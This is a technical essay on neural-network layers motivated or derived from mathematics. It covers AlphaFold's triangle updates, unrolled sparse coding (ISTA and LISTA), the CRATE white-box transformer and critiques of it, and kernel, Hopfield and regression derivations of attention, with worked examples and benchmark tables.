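A component can take its inspiration from a mathematical fact without guaranteeing it. AlphaFold 2, the protein-structure system that DeepMind published in 2021, contains a well-known example. A protein is a chain of units called residues, and the network keeps a list of numbers for every pair of them, which can encode how far apart they are. Real distances obey the triangle inequality,

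$$d_{ij} \le d_{ik} + d_{kj},$$

since going from $i$ to $j$ by way of $k$ cannot be shorter than going directly. The designers therefore included "triangle updates", which revise the numbers for the pair $(i, j)$ by combining those for pairs that involve each third residue $k$.

These triangle updates let the network compare the three sides of a triangle, but they do not force the sides to be consistent. If the weights that produce the update are all zero, the update changes nothing, and inconsistent numbers stay inconsistent. The finished structure would obey the triangle inequality even without the updates, because it consists of points in space, and distances between points in space always obey it. The inequality is a sensible reason to try the component, but whether the component helps has to be tested by experiment.

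AlphaFold 2 did have a guarantee in another part of the model, the one that placed the residues in space. This part was equivariant to rotations and translations by construction, so its result did not depend on the protein's orientation. AlphaFold 3 (2024) produces atom positions with a more general network that has no built-in equivariance. Its designers instead trained it on randomly rotated and shifted copies of each structure.

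The requirement had not changed, since a protein has the same shape whichever way it faces, but the designers now met it by training the network on rotated copies. Such a network may learn to treat all orientations nearly alike, but with some settings of its weights it would not, so someone has to measure how close it comes. The new system's success shows that built-in equivariance was not necessary for a system of this quality, but not whether equivariance would have helped, because the new system also predicts many more kinds of molecule and differs from the old one in several other ways. Testing that would take two networks that differ only in whether equivariance is built in.

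### What holds for every trained model of the class

When the working component matches its proof, the theorem supports definite claims about a trained model that nobody has examined. If a convolutional layer responds to an eye in one part of an image, it will respond the same way to that eye elsewhere in the image, away from the edges and before any downsampling. Kondor and Trivedi give this as one of the main attractions of convolution. The same property also repeats mistakes. If the layer responds to a doorknob as it would to an eye, it will do so wherever the doorknob appears, so an engineer who finds the mistake once knows that moving the camera won't fix it.

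Such claims only relate the model's behaviour on one input to its behaviour on another, so we still have to find out what it does on the first. In the three-number example, the filter $(1, 0, 0)$ copies the signal, $(\tfrac13, \tfrac13, \tfrac13)$ averages it, and $(1, -1, 0)$ measures the change from one position to the next. Even $(0, 0, 0)$, which ignores the input, is equivariant. The theorem holds for all four filters, so we cannot use it to predict which of them training will produce.

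The other theorems also leave open what the network learns. A Deep Sets network ignores the order of its inputs whether its sum encodes their average or their maximum, and a conservation layer balances the energy budget however the network distributes heat. For manifold-constrained hyper-connections, the bound on amplification was available before anyone had trained a model. According to *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026), work on how trained models use the streams has only recently begun.

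## Layers derived as steps of an optimisation algorithm

A theorem about equivariance or conservation fixes one property of a layer and leaves the rest to training. Some derivations aim to produce the whole layer, including its activation function and skip connection. In this approach, called unrolling, the designer defines a quantity that the network's output should make small, picks an iterative algorithm that reduces it, and builds one layer for each step of the algorithm. If the derivation is sound, each layer has a known purpose, and anyone with the trained network can check whether the quantity falls from layer to layer.

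Unrolling began with sparse coding, where an untrained layer exactly matches one step of the algorithm. The most ambitious attempt since then derives the transformer, but with much rougher approximations.

### Sparse coding and the ISTA step

Sparse coding describes a signal $x$ as a sum of a few standard pieces. The pieces are the columns of a matrix $D$, the dictionary, and the code $z$ lists how much of each piece to use, so that $x \approx Dz$. A good code is accurate and mostly zeros. The usual objective trades these off:

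$$\min_z \; \tfrac12\|x - Dz\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1.$$

Here $\|z\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, and $\lambda$ sets the price of using them.

The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, or ISTA, treats the two terms separately. The first term is smooth, so the algorithm takes an ordinary gradient step of size $\eta$ from the current code $z_k$:

$$v = z_k + \eta D^\top(x - Dz_k).$$

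The penalty has a kink at zero. To deal with it, the algorithm looks for a code that stays close to $v$ but also pays the penalty, which means minimising $\tfrac12\|z - v\|^2 + \eta\lambda\|z\|_1$. This splits into a separate problem for each entry. Where the answer is positive, the derivative $z - v + \eta\lambda$ must be zero, so $z = v - \eta\lambda$. Negative entries are the mirror image, and if $v$ lies within $\eta\lambda$ of zero, the best value is exactly zero. Each entry therefore moves towards zero by $\eta\lambda$ and stops if it gets there:

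$$z_{k+1} = S_{\eta\lambda}(v), \qquad S_\theta(v) = \text{sign}(v)\max(|v| - \theta, 0).$$

If the dictionary is the single number 1, with $x = 3$ and $\lambda = 1$, a gradient step from $z = 0$ with $\eta = 1$ reaches 3, and shrinkage brings it back to 2. The next gradient step reaches $2 + (3 - 2) = 3$ and shrinkage brings it back to 2, so the algorithm has finished. The objective is 4.5 at $z = 0$, 3 at $z = 3$ and 2.5 at $z = 2$. With $\eta = 0.5$, the codes are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, and each step halves the remaining distance to 2. Large dictionaries with overlapping pieces require small steps, and the algorithm can then take hundreds of them.

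If the entries of the code must be non-negative, the shrinkage function becomes $\max(v - \eta\lambda, 0)$, which is a ReLU with a bias of $-\eta\lambda$. Requiring a sparse, non-negative code is therefore a reason to choose ReLU over other nonlinear functions.

### LISTA and the weights that still converge

Collecting the terms of the ISTA step gives

$$z_{k+1} = S_\theta(W_1x + W_2z_k), \qquad W_1 = \eta D^\top, \quad W_2 = I - \eta D^\top D, \quad \theta = \eta\lambda.$$

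This is a network layer, except that the original signal $x$ enters again at every layer. In 2010 Gregor and LeCun cut the algorithm off after a few steps and trained $W_1$, $W_2$ and $\theta$ by gradient descent so that the output approximated the code the full algorithm would have found. Their network, LISTA ("learned ISTA"), reached good codes in far fewer steps than ISTA on signals like its training data.

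However, training breaks the connection with the algorithm. ISTA's convergence proof relies on $W_1$ and $W_2$ coming from the same dictionary, and gradient descent does not enforce this.

Chen and colleagues worked out in 2018 how much freedom the weights really have. They considered noise-free signals $x = Dz^*$ with a sparse code $z^*$ and asked what must hold if the output approaches $z^*$ for all such signals as layers are added. Their answer was that the later layers must approach

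$$W_2 = I - W_1D, \qquad \theta = 0.$$

Intuitively, a layer that receives the correct code has to return it unchanged. If $D = 1$, $W_1 = 0.5$ and $W_2 = 0.6$, for example, a long network without a threshold settles where $z = 0.5x + 0.6z$, so $z = 1.25x$, which is 25% above the correct value, $x$. A fixed threshold would also keep pulling the code away from the correct value, so the threshold has to shrink to zero with depth. Chen and colleagues proved that suitable weights of this form exist for sufficiently sparse signals, and that the error then shrinks at least geometrically with depth.

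Two papers from 2019 further limited what the layers can learn. ALISTA computes the weight matrix from the dictionary before training, without any data, and learns only a step size and a threshold for each layer, with an equally good guarantee. Ablin and colleagues studied networks that converge to the minimiser of the penalised objective, rather than to the original code, and proved that the deepest layers must approach ordinary ISTA steps with learned step sizes.

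These theorems make sparse coding the best case for unrolling, because they identify which trained networks still carry out the algorithm. They concern the limit of many layers, so a network with ten layers can violate their conditions and do well on the kind of data it was trained on. They also assume a known dictionary and a sparse coding task, and a language model has neither.

### An objective for the transformer

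In *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*, Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) try to derive the transformer's layers from the steps of an optimisation algorithm, as LISTA's layers are derived from ISTA. Their network is called CRATE, short for "coding rate transformer". They start from the claim that in a good representation, the tokens should lie near a few low-dimensional subspaces (lines or planes through the origin), different subspaces should have little in common, and most entries should be zero.

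To measure this they use the coding rate. If the $N$ tokens are the columns of a matrix $Z$ with $d$ rows, it is

$$R(Z) = \frac12\log\det\left(I + \frac{d}{N\epsilon^2}Z^\top Z\right).$$

The coding rate estimates how much storage the token vectors need at precision $\epsilon$ if they come from a single normal distribution. It grows when the vectors get longer or point in more varied directions. For a single number $z$, with the constants set to 1, it is $\tfrac12\log(1 + z^2)$.

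Let the columns of $U_k$ be a basis for subspace $k$, which has $p$ dimensions, so that $U_k^\top Z$ holds the tokens' coordinates within it. The cost of storing the tokens subspace by subspace is

$$R^c(Z; U) = \sum_{k=1}^K \frac12\log\det\left(I + \gamma(U_k^\top Z)^\top(U_k^\top Z)\right), \qquad \gamma = \frac{p}{N\epsilon^2}.$$

The full objective, the sparse rate reduction, is

$$\max_Z \; R(Z) - R^c(Z; U) - \lambda\|Z\|_0,$$

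where $\|Z\|_0$ counts the nonzero entries.

An example with two tokens in a plane shows how the terms work together. Suppose the subspaces are the two axes and $\epsilon = 1$. If the tokens are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, then $R = 0.69$ and $R^c = 0.41$, a difference of 0.29 before rounding. If both tokens are $(1, 0)$, $R^c$ falls to 0.35, but $R$ falls further, to 0.55, so the difference shrinks to 0.20. The $R$ term therefore discourages the network from compressing its tokens by making them identical. Rotating the first pair by 45 degrees leaves the difference at 0.29 but gives the tokens four nonzero entries instead of two, so the sparsity penalty favours the axes.

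The requirement is less well justified than shift equivariance or energy conservation, because nobody has proved that a network must have such a representation to classify images or predict text. Yu and colleagues also train on an ordinary loss, such as classification error, rather than on this objective. Training sets the $U_k$ separately for each layer, and the objective determines only what the layer does with those subspaces.

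### Attention as an approximate gradient step

Each CRATE layer takes two steps. The first should lower $R^c$, and its gradient is

$$\nabla R^c = \gamma\sum_k U_kU_k^\top Z\left(I + \gamma(U_k^\top Z)^\top(U_k^\top Z)\right)^{-1}.$$

The inverse takes a lot of computation, because there is one $N \times N$ matrix to invert for each subspace. Yu and colleagues approximate it with the first two terms of a series, $(I + A)^{-1} \approx I - A$. This is accurate when $A$ is small. In the scalar case, the exact value at $A = 0.1$ is 0.91 and the approximation is 0.90. The approximation is poor for larger $A$. At $A = 1$ the two values are 0.5 and 0, and at $A = 3$ they are 0.25 and $-2$, which has the wrong sign.

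After this replacement, the gradient contains the matrix $(U_k^\top Z)^\top(U_k^\top Z)$, whose entries are the dot products between tokens within subspace $k$. Yu and colleagues apply a softmax to this matrix so that each token draws mainly on tokens from its own subspace. The softmax is more a design decision than an approximation, because dot products can have any size and either sign, while softmax weights always lie between 0 and 1.

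Finally, they replace $\sum_k U_kU_k^\top Z$ with $Z$, which is reasonable if the subspaces are nearly perpendicular and the tokens lie close to them. A gradient step of size $\kappa$ then becomes

$$Z - \kappa\nabla R^c \approx (1 - \kappa\gamma)Z + \kappa\gamma^2\sum_k U_kU_k^\top Z\,\text{softmax}\left((U_k^\top Z)^\top(U_k^\top Z)\right).$$

The right side looks a lot like multi-head attention with a skip connection and one head per subspace. The main difference is that the queries, keys and values all use the same matrix $U_k^\top$, whereas a standard transformer learns a separate matrix for each.

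Yu and colleagues offer a second argument for the softmax. Suppose a single token comes from one of the subspaces, with a little noise added. The best estimate of the clean token is approximately a weighted sum of the noisy token's projections onto the subspaces, where the weights are a softmax of how much of the token lies in each one. They note that CRATE's attention step reduces to this estimate when there is only one token ($N = 1$), apart from "one minor difference" in how the heads combine. That difference is that CRATE omits the softmax over subspaces. CRATE's own softmax runs over tokens, and with only one token it always equals 1. Neither argument therefore shows that a softmax over tokens is necessary.

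### The ISTA step in place of the feed-forward layer

The second step should reduce what remains of the objective, $\lambda\|Z\|_0 - R(Z)$. The gradient of $R$ also involves an inverse, so Yu and colleagues avoid it. They introduce a square dictionary $D$ whose columns are roughly perpendicular. Since a rotation does not change $R$, rewriting the tokens in terms of $D$ leaves $R$ about the same, and only the sparsity remains to be improved. That is sparse coding with non-negative codes, and one ISTA step gives

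$$Z^{\text{new}} = \text{ReLU}\left(Z + \eta D^\top(Z - DZ) - \eta\lambda\right).$$

A standard transformer has a feed-forward layer in this position, with two learned matrices and an activation function between them. The CRATE version has one matrix and applies the ReLU last.

The step also differs from LISTA in using the tokens $Z$ both as the signal and as the first guess at its code, so each layer takes one step on a new problem instead of continuing the old one. With $D = 1$ and the default $\eta = \lambda = 0.1$, one step turns an entry of 3 into 2.99 and an entry of $-3$ into 0. Most of the zeros therefore probably come from the ban on negative entries, not from the sparsity penalty. The accuracy results fit this, since raising $\lambda$ from 0.02 to 0.5 lowered the ImageNet score only from 70.8% to 70.5%.

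Yu and colleagues describe the move to sparse coding as "not backed up by rigorous theoretical justification". Their appendix gives a more careful derivation, which assumes that the tokens are perpendicular and have length 1. It leads to a similar ReLU layer without the skip connection. That layer scored 68.6% on ImageNet, compared with 70.8% for the simpler version.

### What the trained networks did

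Because the objective is explicit, Yu and colleagues could test whether trained networks optimise it. They measured $R^c$ after each attention step and the share of nonzero entries after each ISTA step, averaging both over 1,000 ImageNet samples. Both fell with depth in most cases, for all four model sizes. The share of nonzero entries rose again in the last layer, which they attribute to the linear classifier that follows it. Untrained networks did not reduce the two quantities effectively.

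These results are encouraging, and very few architectures come with a prediction that can be tested this way. However, the results do not show that the attention step lowers $R^c$, because an ISTA step occurs between one attention output and the next and might cause the fall. A direct test has to compare $R^c$ just before and just after the attention step, using the same subspaces.

The accuracy comparison is with the Vision Transformer, or ViT, a standard transformer that works on patches of an image.

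| Model | Parameters (millions) | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CRATE-Tiny | 6.1 | 66.7 |
| CRATE-Small | 13.1 | 69.2 |
| CRATE-Base | 22.8 | 70.8 |
| CRATE-Large | 77.6 | 71.3 |
| ViT-Tiny | 5.7 | 71.5 |
| ViT-Small | 22.1 | 72.4 |

At about 22 million parameters, CRATE scores 1.6 points lower than ViT, which Yu and colleagues call similar performance. After further training, their scores are often closer on smaller datasets. But the smallest ViT beats the largest CRATE, which has more than 13 times as many parameters.

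The gap is larger under other training methods. In a longer version of the paper, Yu and colleagues report results for DINO, a method that trains on images without labels. A linear classifier on the resulting features scored 67.4% for CRATE-Base and 75.6% for a ViT of about the same size with the same patch size. The longer paper also reports that CRATE-Base reached 79.5% on ImageNet after training on a larger dataset, so the design benefits from more data.

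### The attention step raises the coding rate

The direct test came from Hu, Zou and Xu (2024), in *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models*. They began with a discrepancy in the CRATE paper. The derived step multiplies the skip connection by $1 - \kappa\gamma$, which shrinks the old tokens before adding the attention output. When the paper goes on to define the CRATE layer, this factor has disappeared:

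$$Z^{\text{new}} = Z + \text{MSSA}(Z),$$

where MSSA is the attention term. The pseudocode in the paper's appendix omits the factor too, and simply adds the attention output to its input. The longer version keeps the factor in the derivation and drops it in the definition of the layer in the same way.

The factor comes from the first-order term of the gradient, which makes the tokens smaller. Hu and colleagues point out that dropping this term leaves the second-order term, which has the opposite sign. A descent step on the second-order term alone makes the tokens larger, so it raises the coding rate.

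A single token with a single entry, $z = 1$, shows the effect. Let $\gamma = 1$ and the step size be 0.5. The coding rate $\tfrac12\log(1 + z^2)$ starts at 0.35, and its gradient is $z/(1 + z^2) = 0.5$.

| Update | New $z$ | Coding rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient step | 0.75 | 0.22 |
| Series approximation with both terms | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Softmax added, shrinkage factor kept | 1.00 | 0.35 |
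| Softmax added, shrinkage factor dropped | 1.50 | 0.59 |
| The same with the sign of the attention term reversed | 0.50 | 0.11 |

The exact step lowers the coding rate, and the step without the shrinkage factor raises it. The second and third rows show that restoring the factor would only keep the coding rate unchanged, though with a smaller $\gamma$ it would fall a little. At $z = 2$, even the series with both terms gives a gradient with the wrong sign. The exact gradient is 0.4 but the approximation gives $-6$, so the token jumps to 5.

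Hu and colleagues ran the same comparison on a larger scale. Their toy network had 12 layers that only applied the attention step, without the shrinkage factor, to 196 random tokens of dimension 384 with 6 heads. Both $\gamma$ and the step size were 1, and the $U_k$ were random orthonormal matrices. Every layer raised $R^c$, measured against that layer's own subspaces, and $R^c$ also generally rose from layer to layer. The exact gradient lowered $R^c$ across the layers. The series approximation raised it both with and without the first-order term, which suggests that the dropped term is only part of the problem. With $\gamma = 1$ and tokens of this size, the series is probably far outside the range where it works.

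A rough calculation indicates why the rise was so consistent. Each head has 64 dimensions, as in the $1/\sqrt{d_k}$ example, so if the token entries had variance 1, a token's dot product with itself would be far larger than with other tokens. The softmax would then put almost all its weight on the token itself. If the six subspaces together cover the whole space, each layer roughly doubles every token vector, and longer vectors have a higher coding rate.

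This matters because CRATE, as built, applies layer normalisation before each block, which undoes any such doubling. For example, two tokens of length 1 at an angle of 60 degrees, with one head that covers the whole plane and $\gamma = 1$, have a coding rate of 0.66. Each token's attention weight is 0.62 on itself and 0.38 on the other. Adding the attention output reduces the angle to about 40 degrees but increases the lengths to 1.84, and the coding rate rises to 1.26. Rescaling both tokens to length 1 then lowers it to 0.61, below its starting value.

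So the step can bring similar tokens together while raising the coding rate that Hu and colleagues measured. Their conclusion still stands, because the layer was justified as a descent step on $R^c$ and does not take one. One example with two tokens doesn't show that the normalised layer compresses in general. Showing that would require a derivation that includes the normalisation, and the CRATE paper derives the attention step without it.

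### Free weights in place of the derived output matrix

Besides the shrinkage factor, the derived and built components differ in how the heads' outputs return to the token space. The derivation uses the same matrices $U_k$ that produced the queries and keys. For this step, Yu and colleagues replace them with a new, freely trainable matrix $W$. The original paper gives simpler implementation as the reason, and the longer version adds that $W$ greatly speeds up training.

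When Yu and colleagues put the derived matrix back, ImageNet accuracy fell from 70.8% to 63.3%. This 7.5-point loss is larger than the difference between CRATE-Tiny and CRATE-Large, though they describe the result as reasonable performance. The 70.8% in the comparison with ViT was therefore achieved with a layer that the derivation does not produce.

Training can make $W$ a multiple of the derived matrix, the negative of one, or something unrelated to the subspaces. The weights, rather than the derivation, therefore determine whether the attention step in a trained CRATE lowers or raises $R^c$. Yu and colleagues argue that one can swap any part of CRATE for another with the same conceptual role and still have a white-box network. That seems fair when the replacement is a different sparse coding algorithm, but a free matrix may not keep the role of the one it replaces.

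Hu and colleagues tested several versions of the output matrix on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small images with 10 and 100 classes. All the networks below have 3.9 million parameters except the last, which has 5.7 million because of $W$.

| Output of the attention step | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Derived matrix (CRATE-C) | 76.87 | 43.40 |
| Derived matrix, sign reversed (CRATE-N) | 81.52 | 55.11 |
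| Fixed random matrix | 80.73 | not given |
| Identity matrix | 83.18 | not given |
| Derived matrix, transposed (CRATE-T) | 85.49 | 60.59 |
| Free weights (CRATE) | 86.67 | 62.40 |

CRATE-N subtracts the attention term, so the step lowers the coding rate as originally intended. It beats CRATE-C by 4.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 11.7 on CIFAR-100. Hu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that following the objective more closely improves performance, but the results for the other variants make that hard to accept. A fixed random matrix unrelated to the objective gains almost as much on CIFAR-10, and the identity matrix gains more. CRATE-T, which uses the transposed matrix, does best among the networks of equal size, even though that matrix no longer maps each head's output back to its subspace. A simpler explanation is that the derived matrix is a poor choice and almost any replacement helps.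 Hu and colleagues themselves list as a limitation that CRATE-N does worse than CRATE-T despite following the objective more closely.

The pseudocode also differs from the derivation in smaller ways. It divides the attention scores by the square root of the head dimension, as Vaswani and colleagues did, although the derived formula has no such factor. It also does nothing to keep the $U_k$ or the dictionary $D$ orthonormal during training. Yu and colleagues found that the subspaces given by the trained $U_k$ were roughly perpendicular, more so in later layers, so the orthonormality assumption may hold reasonably well for the $U_k$ in practice.

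### The objective during training

Hu and colleagues also computed the whole objective, $\lambda\|Z\|_0 + R^c - R$, at every layer of CRATE and its variants during training on the CIFAR images. Lower values are better. With random weights, the objective fell almost steadily over the first nine layers and then rose. This happened even in CRATE-C, where the attention step alone should increase $R^c$. They conjecture that the ReLU in the ISTA step also compresses the tokens.

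As the networks became better at classifying during training, the measure rose at nearly every layer in all four variants, which means they did worse on the objective that justified their layers. Hu and colleagues suggest that an untrained network compresses too much and discards useful information, which training then restores. Yu and colleagues found that training improved compression and sparsity, but they measured $R^c$ and the nonzero entries separately, on ImageNet. The results may not conflict, because the combined measure also includes $-R$ and could rise if the tokens as a whole became less spread out. Without separate curves for the three terms, it isn't clear which explanation is right.

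Hu and colleagues trained 64 networks from the CRATE family, stopped each at the same training loss, and compared the objective, averaged over layers, with the gap between validation loss and training loss. For networks of width 384, the rank correlation was 0.445, meaning that the objective and the gap ranked about 72% of pairs of networks in the same order. This was the highest correlation among the 23 measures they tried. The second highest, 0.415, was for a measure based on how confidently a network classifies its examples. A correlation of this size, within one family of small networks, is modest evidence that the objective is related to generalisation.

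A stronger test is to add the objective to the training loss and see whether accuracy improves. Applying it to the last layer raised CRATE-C's accuracy by 0.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.1 on CIFAR-100. CRATE itself gained 0.12 points on each dataset, which could easily be chance. Applying the objective to a randomly chosen layer at each step made all four variants less accurate on CIFAR-10.

### Later designs

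Yu and colleagues said in the first paper that they had made "the simplest possible choices" and that others could refine the approximations. Later designs, several by members of the same group, have changed the layer in different ways.

CRATE-α, from 2024, was designed to improve accuracy. It adds a much wider dictionary and a skip connection to the sparse coding step, and uses a second, independent matrix to turn the codes back into tokens. The base model reached 83.2% on ImageNet and the large model 85.1%. The second matrix again trades fidelity to the derivation for accuracy, since sparse coding uses the same dictionary in both directions but the network performs better when the two matrices are learned separately.

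The Token Statistics Transformer (2025) returns to the coding rate and replaces the series approximation with an upper bound. Lowering an upper bound is a much safer way to lower a quantity than descending on part of a series. For a single number, the bound and the coding rate are the same function, so the step matches the exact gradient in the first row of the scalar table. The resulting layer subtracts its attention term instead of adding it. It also never compares pairs of tokens, so it needs less computation on long sequences but is quite unlike standard attention. This counts against the original claim that compression explains the transformer, because a more careful derivation from the same kind of objective leads to a different component.

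*Attention-Only Transformers via Unrolled Subspace Denoising*, also from 2025, still adds the attention output, but it requires each layer to increase the tokens' signal-to-noise ratio instead of lowering their coding rate. It removes the feed-forward step. Adding the attention output suits this goal because the head for a token's own subspace adds the average of similar tokens, while the other heads add mostly noise, which tends to cancel. The paper proves that the ratio improves with every layer if the tokens follow the subspace model and the network already has the right subspaces. In a trained network, the subspaces come from gradient descent on an ordinary loss, and the theorem doesn't cover whether training finds the right ones.

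## Competing derivations of the attention layer

Vaswani and colleagues built the transformer around attention in 2017 because it performed well. Researchers have since derived the attention formula, or something close to it, from several starting points. CRATE starts from a compression objective. Three other derivations start from a weighted average, a memory and a regression problem, and each matches the transformer's layer exactly only under certain restrictions.

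A small case makes them easier to compare. Suppose that keys have $d_k = 4$ entries, that the query is $q = (2, 0, 0, 0)$, and that the context contains two items:

$$k_1 = (2, 0, 0, 0),\; v_1 = 10, \qquad k_2 = (0, 2, 0, 0),\; v_2 = 0.$$

The query equals the first key. Its dot products with the keys are 4 and 0, and dividing by $\sqrt{4}$ gives scores of 2 and 0. The attention weights are 0.88 and 0.12, as in the earlier softmax example, so the output is 8.8.

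### Attention as a kernel-weighted average

A kernel smoother is a statistical method that estimates an unknown value by averaging known ones, with more weight on the more similar cases. Tsai, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Transformer Dissection*, rewrote attention in this form:

$$\text{output} = \sum_i \frac{\kappa(q, k_i)}{\sum_j \kappa(q, k_j)}\,v_i, \qquad \kappa(q, k) = \exp\left(\frac{q \cdot k}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right).$$

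In the small case the similarities are 7.39 and 1, and the weight of 0.88 is the first item's share of their total.

The formula requires only that the similarity is never negative. Standard kernel theory also requires the kernel to be symmetric and positive semi-definite, which roughly means that it behaves like a dot product in some space. Transformers usually violate the symmetry requirement because they compute queries and keys with different matrices, so the similarity of word A to word B can differ from that of B to A. Under the standard theory, the derivation therefore requires tied weights, $W_Q = W_K$. *Transformers are Deep Infinite-Dimensional Non-Mercer Binary Kernel Machines* (2021) instead uses an asymmetric kernel, which falls outside the standard theory.

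Tsai and colleagues tested how much the restriction reduces performance by training models on two tasks. They measured German-to-English translation by BLEU (overlap with human translations, higher is better) and text prediction by perplexity (how poorly the model predicts the next token, lower is better).

| Kernel | BLEU, separate weights | BLEU, tied weights | Perplexity, separate | Perplexity, tied |
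|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (standard) | 33.98 | 33.78 | 24.10 | 24.01 |
| Gaussian | 34.26 | 34.14 | 24.13 | 24.21 |
| Squared dot product | 32.72 | 32.43 | 25.91 | 26.25 |
| Plain dot product | no convergence | no convergence | no convergence | no convergence |

Tying the weights made little difference. Tsai and colleagues attribute the failure of the plain dot product to negative similarities, which a kernel smoother does not allow. For example, if two items have similarities of 2 and $-2$, which sum to zero, the formula divides by zero. But the Gaussian kernel did about as well as the exponential one, so the derivation gives no particular reason to choose the exponential.

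### Attention as a retrieval step

A Hopfield network is a memory that recovers a stored pattern from an incomplete or noisy cue. It assigns an energy to every possible state and changes the state repeatedly to lower that energy. In a good memory, each stored pattern lies at or near a low point. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, proposed the energy

$$E(\xi) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_i e^{\beta x_i \cdot \xi} + \frac12\|\xi\|^2 + \text{constant},$$

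where the $x_i$ are the stored patterns and $\xi$ is the current state. The first term rewards resemblance to a stored pattern, and the second stops the state from growing without limit. At a low point the gradient is zero, which means that

$$\xi = \sum_i \text{softmax}(\beta X^\top\xi)_i\,x_i,$$

where the columns of $X$ are the patterns. The network sets its new state to the right-hand side. If the patterns are the keys, the starting state is the query and $\beta = 1/\sqrt{d_k}$, the weights in this sum are the attention weights.

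In the small case, the state moves from $(2, 0, 0, 0)$ to $(1.76, 0.24, 0, 0)$ and the energy falls from 1.13 to 1.05. The 0.88 is now the first stored pattern's share of what the memory recalls.

The Hopfield update step returns a mixture of keys, whereas attention returns a mixture of values. Ramsauer and colleagues compute the values from the keys with one more matrix, but a transformer computes them directly from the token. In the original base model, each head reduces 512 numbers to a key of 64, so a value can carry information that the key has lost. *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) states the match only for a single head whose projection matrices leave their inputs unchanged.

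A Hopfield network can repeat its step, but an attention layer takes only one, and the next layer has new keys. Ramsauer and colleagues prove that one step is enough if the patterns are well separated, but the two keys in the small case are not. Although the query starts exactly on the first pattern, repeating the step gives weights of 0.82 and 0.18, then 0.78 and 0.22, and the state drifts away from that pattern towards the average of the two keys.

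If the keys were twice as long and the query half as long, the scores would still be 2 and 0, so the first step would still give 0.88 and 0.12, but the second step would put more than 99% of the weight on the first item. We therefore can't tell from an attention weight of 0.88 whether the memory has stored the item.

### Attention as a fitted estimate

*Test-time regression* (Wang, Shi and Fox, 2025) treats the context as a small dataset in which the keys are inputs and the values are target outputs. The layer fits a function to these pairs and evaluates it at the query. It fits a new function for every sequence, even at test time, which explains the name.

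Softmax attention results if the function is a constant $c$ and items near the query count for more:

$$\min_c \; \frac12\sum_i \exp\left(-\frac{\|k_i - q\|^2}{2\sqrt{d_k}}\right)\|v_i - c\|^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best $c$ is the weighted average of the values. In the small case, the squared distances from the query are 0 and 8, so the items have weights 1 and $e^{-2} = 0.135$. The fitted constant is $10/1.135 = 8.8$, and the two items' shares of influence on the fit are 0.88 and 0.12. This is also a kernel smoother, but the regression adds a reason for averaging, since the average minimises a squared error.

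To get from distances to dot products, we expand $\|k_i - q\|^2 = \|k_i\|^2 + \|q\|^2 - 2q \cdot k_i$. The term $\|q\|^2$ is the same for every item, so it cancels, but $\|k_i\|^2$ cancels only if all the keys have the same length. If the second key were $(0, 4, 0, 0)$, the scores would still be 2 and 0, so attention would use the same weights of 0.88 and 0.12, but the regression would use 0.99 and 0.01.

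Some transformers already normalise their queries and keys to make training more stable. Wang and colleagues present their derivation as the missing justification for this practice, and call normalisation mathematically necessary for softmax attention to be this kind of regression. Zuo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Local Linear Attention*, do not consider it strictly necessary, because the term left over without normalisation can act as a form of position encoding.

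I don't think the derivation explains the stability in either case, because it concerns the quality of a fit, not the behaviour of gradients. Also, if keys and queries have length 1, no score can exceed $1/\sqrt{d_k}$, which is 1/8 for keys with 64 entries. Scores of 1/8 and 0 give weights of 0.53 and 0.47, so a head that needs to pick out one item would need a narrower kernel than the derivation uses.

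### What several derivations add

Roscher and colleagues quote Charles's 2018 remark that the mathematical interpretation of neural networks "appears to mimic a type of Rorschach test", in which people describe what they see in inkblots. Attention is a good example of this. Hu and colleagues list further accounts that connect attention to systems of interacting particles and to human-readable programs.

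The same passage in Roscher and colleagues can also support a reply, because it describes principal component analysis and the Kalman filter as classical methods that are better understood for having several derivations each. Principal component analysis finds the line that best summarises a cloud of points. It can be derived by maximising the spread of the points along the line or by minimising their total squared distance to it. By Pythagoras' theorem, each point's squared distance from the centre is the sum of a part along the line and a part perpendicular to it. The total is fixed, so maximising one part minimises the other. Someone who knows both derivations knows that the line that keeps the most variation also loses the least information, as measured by squared error.

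The two derivations of principal component analysis lead to the same method under the same conditions, but the derivations of attention agree only when all their restrictions hold. A trained transformer usually does not meet these restrictions, because it has separate query and key matrices, values that do not come from the keys, and keys of different lengths. The three derivations are better seen as describing different but related layers.

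The three derivations are useful in practice because they suggest different changes to the layer. The natural change on the Hopfield account is to take more retrieval steps, which in the small case lowers the first item's weight from 0.88 to 0.82. The natural change on the regression account is to fit a sloping function instead of a constant. With only a slight penalty on the slope, that function passes through both items and returns 10, as if the first weight had risen to 1. Both accounts yield the existing layer, but these changes would move its output in opposite directions, so experiments on the new layers could favour one account over the other.

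A derivation could also gain support by predicting what trained heads do. Ramsauer and colleagues examined the heads of BERT, a language model from 2018, and counted how many of the largest attention weights were needed to total 0.90. They took a large count to mean that the head averages over many stored patterns. Heads in the lower layers mostly averaged over more than half of the tokens. Heads in the middle layers often averaged over either many tokens or very few, and most heads in the last layers fell in between.

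This is a useful description of BERT, but it gives little support to the Hopfield derivation in particular. The count uses only the attention weights, so a supporter of the kernel account could interpret the same numbers as broad and narrow smoothing. In the small case, the count is 2 whether or not the memory has stored the first item. A more specific test would repeat the retrieval step with a trained head's keys and check whether the state stays near one of them.

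Tsai and colleagues used the kernel account to design a layer that multiplies one symmetric kernel for content by another for position. It reached a BLEU of 34.71, compared with 33.98 for the original transformer's method. Its perplexity was 24.28, slightly worse than Transformer-XL's 24.10, but it used a third fewer attention parameters. Transformer-XL already multiplied separate kernels for content and position, so the main new result is that the symmetric version works about as well.

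### Layers designed from a regression objective

The regression account has led to more new layers than the other two. Most of them replace the local constant with a single matrix $M$ that should turn every key into its value:

$$\min_M \; \frac12\sum_i\|v_i - Mk_i\|^2.$$

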